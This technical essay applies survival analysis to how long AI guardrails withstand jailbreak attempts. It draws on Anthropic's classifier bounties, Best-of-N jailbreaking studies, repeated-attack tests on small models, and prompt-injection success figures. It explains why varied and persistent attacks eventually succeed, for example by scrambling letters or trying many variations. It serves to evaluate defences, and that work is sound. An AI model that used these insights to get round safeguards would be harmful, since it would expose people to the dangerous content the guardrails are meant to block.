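| Low | 3,242 | 1,080 hours |
| Middle | 4,720 | 1,580 hours |
| High | 7,417 | 2,480 hours |

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, so it did not count the report. Excluding the report is reasonable when judging only the classifier. But people use the whole product, and an attacker can use the extra text whichever part of the system failed.

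If that report counts as a break, the lower bound falls from T/3 to T/4.7, or from about 1,080 hours to 680 for the low estimate. This is because the probability of at most one break in T hours is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.7.

The prototype achieved its record by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its lifetime is weak evidence of how long a usable guardrail would last. Anthropic described the prototype's computing needs as high but gave no figure. The improved version increased refusals much less and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking that version when Anthropic published the result.

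### The public demonstration

The public test in February 2025 challenged participants to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight. Anthropic credited one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak, which fed the model parts of one answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. The other two had no single technique that met the contest's rules.

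These breaks don't refute the bound of about 1,000 hours. The 339 participants who passed at least one question worked for about 3,700 hours over seven days, or roughly 530 hours a day. At that pace, a guardrail with a mean lifetime of 1,000 hours would last about two days on average, and this one lasted five.

The two tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison. The demonstration had fewer questions, on a narrower subject, and an automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real criminal would get. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in a real product it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The prizes may have drawn more effort into the later days, so the guardrail might not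 have gone five days without a break if they had been offered from the start.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic later tested a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, and the designs that led to it. The older design checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer so that its meaning was clear only alongside the request. An "exchange classifier" fixes this by reading both together, but it costs more to run. The two-stage version reduces that cost by using a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

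Participants again had to get detailed answers to questions about weapons. This time there were eight questions, and rewards went up to $35,000. To pass, an answer still needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that passed on more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
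|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Unlike the prototype, the production version is a practical guardrail. It adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, and its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

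Testers attacked the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the lower bound on its mean lifetime is about 580 hours. The prototype's bound is higher, but only because its test was longer. Neither guardrail failed during its test, so the bounds cannot show which is stronger.

Testers did find one high-risk vulnerability in the same 1,736 hours. If they find such vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the best estimate of the mean time between them is 1,736 hours, with a lower bound of about 370 hours. This vulnerability got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions, which might be enough for some attackers.

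Anthropic reports that the production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but this rate is based on a single find, which is weak evidence for the ranking. If the production version were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, a test with 198,000 queries would still find at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time. The production version also took the longest to yield a first high-risk vulnerability, at 30 hours, but this comparison favours designs with few finds. The quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the two guardrails are equally strong.

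A zero in the table does not prove that a guardrail is strong. The two-stage version's bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but expert testers working outside the bounty found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's result therefore applies only to attackers like its participants.

### Adding up hours from many people

The zero-break bound treats one hour from each of 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 hours from one person. Quanterion notes that if the hazard is constant, only the total test time matters, not the number of units. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* gives the example of 70 fans that each run for 200 hours without failing. Their total of 14,000 hours gives a 95% lower bound of about 4,670 hours on a fan's mean lifetime, although no fan has run for more than 200 hours.

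This can work for fans if they are all alike and do not wear out. A fan that starts to wear out after 1,000 hours would pass the same test but fail long before the bound. The assumption fits attackers even less well, because they differ in skill and learn from their failures.

The prototype's 3,000 hours are about 16 hours for each of the 183 participants, or 26 hours using the middle estimate. Suppose an attacker has no chance of success during the first 50 hours, while learning how a guardrail reacts, and a constant hazard of 0.02 per hour after that. The mean time to a break is 50 + 1/0.02 = 100 hours. If 183 people each stop after 16 hours, none of them can succeed, and the T/3 rule gives a lower bound of about 1,000 hours, ten times the true mean.

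The error matters most for someone who persists for 300 hours. A mean of at least 1,000 hours implies that such a person succeeds at most 1 − e^(−300/1,000) = 26% of the time. In the example, the person has 250 hours left after the learning period and succeeds 1 − e^(−250 × 0.02) = 99% of the time.

The later tests suggest that learning times about this long are realistic. The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks in the older design reported working 27 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The average participant in the prototype test may therefore have stopped too early, although some must have worked much longer than the average. The 27-hour average doesn't estimate the older design's lifetime because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, just as the 5-hour median left out the unbroken guardrails.

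We can draw a weaker conclusion from the prototype test without assuming a constant hazard. Suppose each participant independently had the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak in the time they spent. The probability that all 183 fail is (1 − p)^183, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with a similar amount of work. This bound doesn't apply to people who work for 300 hours. Even for short attempts, it is consistent with about 16 of 1,000 attackers succeeding.

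The public demonstration is consistent with this. Its 339 more successful participants worked for about 11 hours each. Of them, 1.2% passed all eight questions and 0.3% found a universal jailbreak. If enough people try, someone can break a guardrail within a week even when nearly everyone else fails.

A test aimed at persistent attackers would need to keep some people working for hundreds of hours. Ten people working 300 hours each would total 3,000 hours, the same as the prototype test. If none of them succeeded, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 26% by the same calculation for individuals, since (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 5%. That is a modest result for so much work, but it applies to the kind of attacker the developer is worried about. Developers can also report each participant's hours to show how much of the total came from long attempts.

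### Lower bounds for individual prompts

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) developed a lower bound on the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The bound does not require a constant hazard. If every response has the same independent chance p of being unsafe, the mean number is 1/p. When p is one in a million, the first unsafe response takes a million responses on average, so someone who draws ten will almost certainly see only safe ones.

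The team aims to predict a number L for each new prompt so that, for 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response is the L-th or later. They first train a model to predict from a prompt's text how soon an unsafe response will appear. These predictions may be wrong, so the team checks and corrects them on a separate set of prompts, a process called calibration.

Sampling every prompt thousands of times would take too much compute. The team therefore chooses some of the calibration prompts at random, with probabilities that depend on how many responses each is likely to need. It samples the chosen prompts up to a preset limit and skips the rest. To make up for the skipped prompts, a chosen prompt counts more if it was less likely to be chosen. For example, a prompt that had a one-in-four chance counts four times.

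Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, each with a one-in-four chance of being chosen, and 30 of the chosen prompts produce an unsafe response before their predicted L. The estimated share of wrong bounds is 30 × 4 / 1,000 = 12%. This is above the permitted 10%, so the team has to lower its predictions of L until the estimate is 10% or less.

The limits must not depend on the responses. If the team stopped sampling a prompt whenever its answers began to look risky, the censoring would no longer be independent and the correction would fail. Within that rule, the team can use the budget where it helps most. It chooses the probabilities so that no prompt needs a very large weight, because a few heavily weighted prompts would make the estimate unstable.

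The resulting guarantee holds for any language model, even if the original predictions are poor. It also holds when each response depends on earlier ones, as when an automated attack rewrites its prompt after every refusal. But the guarantee includes a margin for error that grows with the largest weight and shrinks with more calibration prompts. With 20,000 prompts, weights of up to four and 95% confidence, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the guaranteed share is about 83% rather than 90%.

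Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier labelled each one as toxic or not. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler way of spending the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

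The experiment shows that the statistics work, but it did not involve a strong guardrail or people trying to break one. "Unsafe" meant whatever the automatic classifier labeled toxic, and the team acknowledges that the classifier's errors could affect the bounds.

The 90% also applies to prompts as a whole, not to any particular group. Suppose 95% of prompts never lead to an unsafe response, and the other 5% are jailbreaks that always succeed before their predicted L. The bounds then hold for 95% of prompts, more than the promised 90%, but fail for every jailbreak. For the same reason, a developer can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

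New prompts must also come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Attackers violate this condition when they search for prompts that the developer has not seen. The team suggests recalibrating as users' behaviour changes, but a new jailbreak can do harm before the developer has collected enough examples of it.

This method keeps its bound within what the team has sampled by capping L at a number of responses that the budget allows. The T/3 rule, by contrast, turned 16 hours per person into a bound of 1,000 hours. A similar method for human attackers would have to treat each attacker as one case and watch some of them for as long as the bound is meant to last. Those attackers would also have to be a random sample of the people the developer wants to stop, which a bug bounty probably wouldn't provide because criminals are unlikely to sign up.

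## The hazard function and what its shape means

The T/3 rule assumes a constant hazard, but the hazard often changes. Guardrails A and B, for example, had the same attack success rate after ten attempts, but A's hazard was 0.5 at the first attempt and zero afterwards, while B's was zero for the first nine attempts and 0.5 at the tenth.

### Hazards for attempts and for hours

When the clock counts separate attempts, the hazard is a probability:

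h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t) = (S(t−1) − S(t)) / S(t−1).

The top of the fraction is the share of targets that break at attempt t, and the bottom is the share that were still unbroken just before it. Multiplying the chances of getting past each attempt, as the Kaplan-Meier estimator does, gives back the survival function:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

For example, hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the first three attempts give S(3) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

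On a continuous clock, such as hours of work, the chance of a break at any exact instant is zero. The hazard is then a rate, the chance of a break in a very short interval divided by the length of that interval. In terms of the survival function,

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), and S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve and H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. For the attacker who spends 50 hours learning and then has a hazard of 0.02 per hour, H(100) = 50 × 0 + 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the guardrail survives 100 hours with probability e^(−1), or 37%.

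A hazard rate can be greater than 1. For example, a constant hazard of 2 per hour means that guardrails last half an hour on average. A constant chance p per attempt corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small.

### What makes a hazard rise or fall

The hazard is constant if nothing relevant changes between attempts. If the hazard is 0.01, the chance of a break is 1% on the first attempt and still 1% after 500 failures. The hazard is nearly constant when a program keeps sending the same request to the same model, in a new conversation each time.

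The hazard rises when attackers learn from refusals, share what they find or get better tools. Engineers call a rising hazard "wear-out", but here the classifier stays the same while the attackers improve. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, all four people who got through the eight questions did so on the sixth or seventh day. If each had been equally likely to succeed on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. So the hazard per day probably rose, though the prizes may explain the increase without any gain in skill.

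The hazard falls when attackers try their best ideas first and then run out. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 automated attacks by the number of requests they send to the guarded model. Three of them use a short list of ready-made templates for disguising a request. One list of eight templates worked on an average of 24.1% of requests across five models. The team sent each template once, with the randomness in the model's answers turned off. Repeating a template would have gained nothing, so the hazard of that attack is zero after the eighth attempt.

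Developers can lower the hazard too. As He and colleagues point out, repeated hostile requests can lead to rate limits, warnings or a suspended account. These measures reduce the hazard per day because the attacker sends fewer requests, but each request that reaches the model is as likely to succeed as before.

A hazard can fall even when neither the attack nor the guardrail changes, because the easiest targets break first and the harder ones remain. Anyone who overlooks this can mistake a difference between targets for a change over time.

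### Sixty prompts and ten attempts

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) estimated hazards for three small open-weight models that run on a laptop. Topol used 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. He sent each prompt up to ten times, with the same wording and in a new conversation each time, and stopped at the first break. An answer counted as a break if it fulfilled the request, or refused the overall goal but gave practical steps towards it.

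| Model | Prompts that broke | S(5) | S(10) | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 attempts |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 attempts |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 attempts |

The medians don't fit the survival curves. A median of 2 for Phi-3 Mini would mean that at least half of the prompts had broken by the second attempt, but 57% were still unbroken after the fifth. The correct median lies between 6 and 10 attempts. For the other two models, at least 90% of prompts survived all ten attempts, so their medians are "not reached". Topol appears to have taken the medians from the broken prompts alone.

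This mistake can make the result of a single prompt look like a finding. The study contrasts a median of 7 attempts for Llama 3.2 on misinformation with 1 for Phi-3 Mini. Llama's guardrails broke on only one of the 20 misinformation prompts, so the 7 is just the attempt at which that happened. The survival curves are sound and clearly show that Phi-3 Mini is the weakest of the three models.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. On 749 test cases with human labels, it agreed with the humans 76.5% of the time, disagreed 17.1% of the time and gave an inconclusive verdict on the rest. These figures don't show how many of the disagreements were harmless answers judged as breaks. If the judge made that mistake on 1% of harmless answers, about 10% of prompts would record a false break within ten attempts. Llama 3.2 broke on 10% of prompts and Qwen 3 on 7%, so errors at this rate could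 explain all of their breaks, but not Phi-3 Mini's breaks on 52% of prompts.

Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell during the test. Of its 60 prompts, 26 broke in the first five attempts, and 5 of the remaining 34 broke in the next five. The average hazard per attempt was about 11% in the first five attempts and about 3% in the next five. Topol interprets the high early hazard as a "vulnerability window" in which the guardrails weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window.

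But each attempt already began with an empty conversation, so there was nothing to reset. The model had no memory of earlier attempts and its weights did not change. Each prompt therefore had a constant hazard, meaning it was as likely to succeed on the tenth attempt as on the first. The overall hazard fell because the prompts differed in how likely they were to succeed.

### Why the easy prompts leave first

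Suppose testers have 1,000 prompts. Half are easy and break with probability 0.5 at every attempt, and half are hard and break with probability 0.01. The table shows how many of each are still unbroken, on average, before each attempt.

| Attempt | Easy prompts left | Hard prompts left | Share that are easy | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.255 |
| 2 | 250 | 495 | 34% | 0.174 |
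| 3 | 125 | 490 | 20% | 0.110 |
| 4 | 63 | 485 | 11% | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1 | 457 | 0.2% | 0.011 |

At the first attempt, the hazard is the average of 0.5 and 0.01, or 0.255. About half of the easy prompts then drop out, but nearly all of the hard ones remain, so the average falls to 0.174 at the second attempt and 0.110 at the third. By the tenth attempt, almost every remaining prompt is hard and the overall hazard is close to 0.01, even though the hazard of each individual prompt has stayed the same.

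The same thing happens with any mixture. The overall hazard h(t) is the average chance of success among the prompts that are still unbroken. If V(t) is the variance of those chances, a measure of how much they differ, then

h(t+1) = h(t) − V(t) / (1 − h(t)).

At the first attempt in the example, each prompt's chance differs from the average by 0.245, so V = 0.245² = 0.060. The hazard drops by 0.060 / 0.745 = 0.081, from 0.255 to 0.174.

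Since a variance can't be negative, the true overall hazard in this kind of test can only fall or stay level. Any measured rise must come from chance or inconsistent judging. Topol advises against using a model with a rising hazard for long-running assistants, but testers would have to continue the same conversation to find such a model, because they can't detect it by repeating identical prompts in fresh conversations.

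Testers can check for a real vulnerability window by sending all 60 prompts ten times each, even after a prompt succeeds, and comparing the share of successes at each attempt. In the mixture, that share stays at 25.5% from the first attempt to the tenth because no prompt drops out. If the guardrail weakened during the first few attempts, the share would change.

The correct reading also leads to different advice. A developer gains little by watching only the first six attempts, because an attacker who switches to a new prompt starts again with that prompt's full chance of success. A run of failures suggests that the prompt is hard and that the attacker should try another. Topol's suggestion that red teams save compute by starting with prompts that tend to break early still makes sense, since it relies only on some prompts being easier than others.

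### From constant hazards to a power law

Real prompts don't fall neatly into two groups. A more realistic model lets the hazard λ vary continuously from prompt to prompt, and the gamma distribution is a convenient choice because the calculation has a simple answer. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. Its density, which shows how common each value of λ is, equals

b^a × λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) / Γ(a),

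where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

A prompt with hazard λ survives N attempts with probability e^(−λN). To find the overall survival, we average this over all prompts. Multiplying the density by e^(−λN) changes e^(−bλ) into e^(−(b+N)λ), which gives another gamma curve with b + N in place of b. The area under λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+N)λ) is Γ(a) / (b+N)^a, so Γ(a) cancels and

S(N) = (b / (b + N))^a.

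The overall hazard is a / (b + N). It starts at a/b, the average hazard across prompts, and falls as N grows, even though each prompt's hazard is constant. Once N is much larger than b, S(N) is close to (b/N)^a. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides S by 10^a.

Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these results with a constant hazard and with a gamma mixture with a = 0.5 and b = 10, values chosen to roughly match the results.

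| Attempts | Measured success | Constant hazard | Gamma mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 29% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 70% |

The constant hazard predicts the attackers' success rate almost correctly for ten attempts but greatly overestimates it for 100. The mixture does much better, though it still misses by up to 7 percentage points. The constant hazard is even further off for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that an attack on one configuration without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. A constant hazard of 17.8% would have reached 99% by the 24th attempt. These figures alone can't show whether the targets differed or the attackers used their best ideas first, since either would make the hazard fall.

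Researchers first saw the power law in jailbreaks when they tried many random variations of each prompt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024) scrambled letters and changed capitalisation in 159 HarmBench requests, up to 10,000 times each. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of requests succeeded within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000, so a hundred times as many attempts reduced the unbroken share only from 59% to 22%. Each variation is a new random draw, so every request should still have a constant hazard, equal to its average chance of success over all variations.

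When Hughes and colleagues instead repeated the unaltered requests 500 times, success rose much more slowly. Varying the text made the success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high on three leading models of the time. Repeating identical requests, as in Topol's test, is therefore a poor guide to how a model would withstand even this crude attack.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the pattern using the same data. They confirmed that the chance of continued failure falls exponentially for each request, as a constant hazard implies, even where the average over all requests follows a power law. They also proved that the power law's exponent depends only on the hardest requests. For an exponent of a, the share of requests whose chance of success per attempt is below some small value x must be roughly proportional to x^a. If a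 is 0.5, a tenth as many requests fall below one in a million as below one in 10,000, so some very hard requests always remain.

Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. The share of its requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law. Every request broke within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

### The hardest prompt takes over

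Every test uses a limited list of prompts, and one of them is the hardest. If the list has P prompts and prompt i succeeds with probability p_i at each attempt, then

S(N) = [(1 − p_1)^N + (1 − p_2)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N] / P.

Each term shrinks exponentially, and the one with the smallest p shrinks most slowly. After enough attempts, the others are negligible and S(N) is about (1 − p_min)^N / P. The overall hazard then levels off at p_min. Biroli estimates in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) that this happens after roughly 1/p_min attempts.

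Biroli tested this with 400 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, making 10,000 random variations of each for two small Qwen models. The measured curve followed a smooth law for varied prompts at first, then became exponential. The change came earlier in smaller random subsets of the prompts, as one would expect if the hardest prompt causes it.

A different explanation comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They derive the formula

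S(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

which combines a power law with an exponential. Its hazard is approximately ν/N + μ, so it falls towards a minimum of μ instead of zero. They attribute this minimum to the strength of the attack. A weak attack leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero, while a strong one gives every prompt at least some chance of success. In their experiments, attack success against a strong GPT model still followed a power law, but against the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B it rose faster.

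The two explanations use nearly the same mathematics, because μ is the hazard of the hardest prompt in both. They differ on whether harder prompts exist outside the list, which testers can check by adding prompts. If the curve turns exponential later as prompts are added, the list was too short. If the turning point doesn't move, the attack has probably set a real minimum hazard. Biroli's results on subsets support the first explanation for random variations. They don't settle the case of Halder and colleagues, who used text optimised to unlock the model, which could plausibly raise the chance of success for every prompt.

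The judge can also create a minimum hazard. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, every prompt appears to have a hazard of at least f, and the curve turns exponential however long the list is. Biroli had two automatic judges label the same answers from the smaller Qwen model. Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and HarmBench's own classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind human check, only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench's classifier flagged.

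With Granite's labels, the curve turned exponential after about 100 attempts. With the stricter judge, it had not done so after 10,000, and Biroli's model predicts it would take about 20,000. Even for the hardest prompt, Granite flagged at least 90 of 10,000 answers. Many of these flags were probably false, so the early turn may reflect Granite's errors as much as the guardrails.

### Predicting larger budgets

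Testers often want to know what would happen after more attempts than they can run. The simplest method treats the share of attempts in which each prompt succeeded as its true chance of success. If a hard prompt never succeeded in 100 attempts, this method estimates its chance as zero and predicts that it will never succeed, though its true chance might be 1 in 200.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a distribution to all the prompts together. They use the beta distribution, which plays the same role for probabilities between 0 and 1 as the gamma distribution does for rates. It also leads to a power law, with an exponent α. If S(n) is the unbroken share after n attempts, the predicted share after a larger number N is

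S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The predicted share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%.

The team used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, across three attacks, two models and two judges. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. But a small error in the success rate can be a large relative error in the share still unbroken. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the method predicted 89.44% success and the actual figure was 92.62%, so the predicted unbroken share was 10.6% instead of 7.4%, more than two-fifths too high.

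Biroli argues that no fixed exponent exists. In the gamma model, the exponent measured at *N* attempts is *aN* / (*b* + *N*), which rises and then levels off at *a*. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli's model assumes fewer extremely hard prompts than the gamma and beta distributions do, so the exponent keeps growing slowly with *N*.

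Each method then predicted survival up to 10,000 attempts from the first 100. Biroli's predictions were off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, depending on the model and the judge. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.26 to 1.95, and a simple power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20. These results cover only two small models from one family, but they show how risky it is to extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart to 100 times as many attempts.

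Prompts that never broke the model have to stay in the calculation as censored observations, because dropping the hardest prompts makes the model look weaker than it is. When Biroli left out prompts that had too few successes to fit individually, the typical chance of success against Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6% to 13% per attempt.

A short list of prompts causes a different problem because it can leave out the rare requests that are hardest to break. Suppose that hazards across all possible requests follow the gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 10. After 100,000 attempts, 1% of requests are still unbroken, which is one request on a list of 100. If the hardest request on the list has a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per attempt, the list's expected unbroken share after a million attempts is about 0.01 × e^(−10), or one in two million. For all possible requests, the share is 0.3%. The list's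 result is accurate for its own prompts, but it greatly understates how many of all possible requests remain unbroken. The difference is only about 0.3% of requests, though these may well be the ones that the developer guards most carefully.

The attempt budget can change which attack looks stronger. He and colleagues tested two attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, one that used a second model to search for better prompts and one that tried random variations. After five attempts, the search had broken 60.5% of requests and random variation 43.5%. After 100 attempts, random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The search broke many requests early but then slowed, while random variation kept breaking the harder ones.

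Some requests might never get past the guardrails. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fit attack success against computing effort with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Levelling off below 100% implies that the attack will never succeed on some requests, whereas a power law implies that it will eventually succeed on all of them.

Early results may not distinguish the two. The gamma mixture with a = 0.5 and b = 10 leaves 71% of requests unbroken after 10 attempts and 30% after 100. The curve 0.30 + 0.70 × e^(−0.054N), in which 30% of requests never break and the rest have a constant hazard, gives the same percentages. Testing to 1,000 attempts would be enough to tell them apart, because the first predicts that 10% of requests are still unbroken and the second predicts 30%. After 10,000 attempts, the predictions are 3% and 30%.

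## Comparing survival curves in attack experiments

A developer with survival curves for two guardrails wants to know whether the difference is real and how large it is. Statisticians have several methods for this, and the best choice depends mainly on whether one guardrail is better by the same proportion throughout the test.

### The log-rank test

The log-rank test compares the number of breaks observed for each guardrail with the number expected if both guardrails had the same hazard. At each time a break occurs, the test divides the expected breaks between the guardrails in proportion to the number of targets each still has under attack.

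For example, guardrails A and B both failed on 50 of 100 requests within ten attempts, but all of A's breaks came at the first attempt and all of B's at the tenth.

| Attempt | Under attack, A | Under attack, B | Breaks | Expected in A | Observed in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100 | 41.7 | 50 |

A had 8.3 more breaks than expected. If the hazards were equal, the standard deviation of this difference would be about 4.1, so a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Topol used the same test on his three small models.

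The totals also give a rough hazard ratio, which is the hazard of one guardrail divided by the hazard of the other. The tutorial *Meta-Analysis Using Time-to-Event Data* divides each group's observed breaks by its expected breaks, then divides one result by the other. For A and B this is (50/41.7) / (50/58.3) = 1.4.

That figure is misleading because A's hazard was never 1.4 times B's. It was infinitely higher than B's at the first attempt and zero at the tenth. A's later shortfall of 16.7 breaks partly cancelled its early excess of 25. If the testers had stopped after nine attempts, the hazard ratio would have been infinite.

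### The Cox model

The Cox model estimates how much a factor, such as a new guardrail or the language of an attack, multiplies the hazard. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can have any shape. If x is 1 for the new guardrail and 0 for the old one, the hazard ratio is e^β.

The baseline hazard cancels out, so we don't need to know it. Suppose 30 targets behind guardrail A and 60 behind guardrail B are still unbroken, and A's hazard is r times B's. When the next target breaks, the probability that it is one of A's is 30r / (30r + 60), or 50% if r is 2. The Cox estimate is the value of r that makes the observed order of breaks most likely. With a single factor, testing whether r differs from 1 in this model is essentially the log-rank test, as *Simultaneous inference procedures for the comparison of multiple characteristics* explains.

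The model relies on proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays the same throughout the test. On a continuous clock, one survival curve is then a power of the other:

S_A(t) = S_B(t)^r.

With a ratio of 2, A has a 25% chance of surviving to the time that B has a 50% chance of reaching. Curves that follow this rule cannot cross.

### When one hazard ratio misleads

Hazards can stop being proportional even if a new guardrail reduces the chance of a break by the same proportion on every prompt. In the earlier mixture, 500 easy prompts break with probability 0.5 at each attempt, and 500 hard ones break with probability 0.01. Suppose a new guardrail halves both probabilities.

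| Attempt | Hazard, old | Hazard, new | Hazard ratio | Still unbroken, old | Still unbroken, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.128 | 0.50 | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.63 | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 1.19 | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 2.07 | 45.3% | 50.4% |

The new guardrail is better on every prompt at every attempt, and its survival curve stays higher throughout. Yet by the tenth attempt it seems to have twice the hazard of the old one, because attackers have already broken the old guardrail on nearly all of its easy prompts, while the new one still has some left.

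Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe the same effect in a hypothetical cancer trial. The treatment halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for patients without them, but the hazard ratio for all patients together drifts away from 0.5. They recommend comparing survival curves instead.

In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is usually small in medicine. They simulated trials in which half of the patients had a hidden trait that raised their hazard. A trait that multiplied the hazard by five or less weakened the estimated effect by less than 20% on a logarithmic scale. The ratio falsely changed direction only when the trait multiplied the hazard by about 20 or more, and they say traits that strong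 almost never occur in epidemiology.

Prompts can easily differ that much. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, many requests broke within 100 variations while others survived 10,000. Their hazards probably differed by a factor of 100 or more, so the reassurance from medicine does not apply to jailbreaks. Testers can avoid most of the problem by trying both guardrails on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. In the mixture, the ratio is 0.5 at every attempt within both the easy group and the hard group.

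Survival curves sometimes cross, as they did for the two attacks that He and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Searching for better prompts was ahead after five attempts, but random variation was ahead after 100, so no single ratio can describe the difference. The log-rank test can miss it too, because the early and late gaps cancel out. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 medical studies in which curves crossed in 47%, and 70% of those studies still used the log-rank test.

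### Accelerated failure time models

An accelerated failure time model describes a guardrail's advantage as a stretch of the time axis. If a new guardrail stretches time by a factor a, then

S_new(t) = S_old(t / a).

With a = 2, a median lifetime of 5 hours becomes 10 hours, and all other points on the curve also come twice as late.

Stretching time by a factor of two can differ a lot from halving the hazard. For the attacker who spends 50 hours learning and then has a hazard of 0.02 per hour, halving the hazard leaves the learning period unchanged, while stretching time also doubles it to 100 hours.

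| Guardrail | Learning period | Hazard afterwards | Mean lifetime | Chance of surviving 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 hours | 0.02 | 100 hours | 37% |
| New, hazard halved | 50 hours | 0.01 | 150 hours | 61% |
| New, time doubled | 100 hours | 0.01 | 200 hours | 100% |

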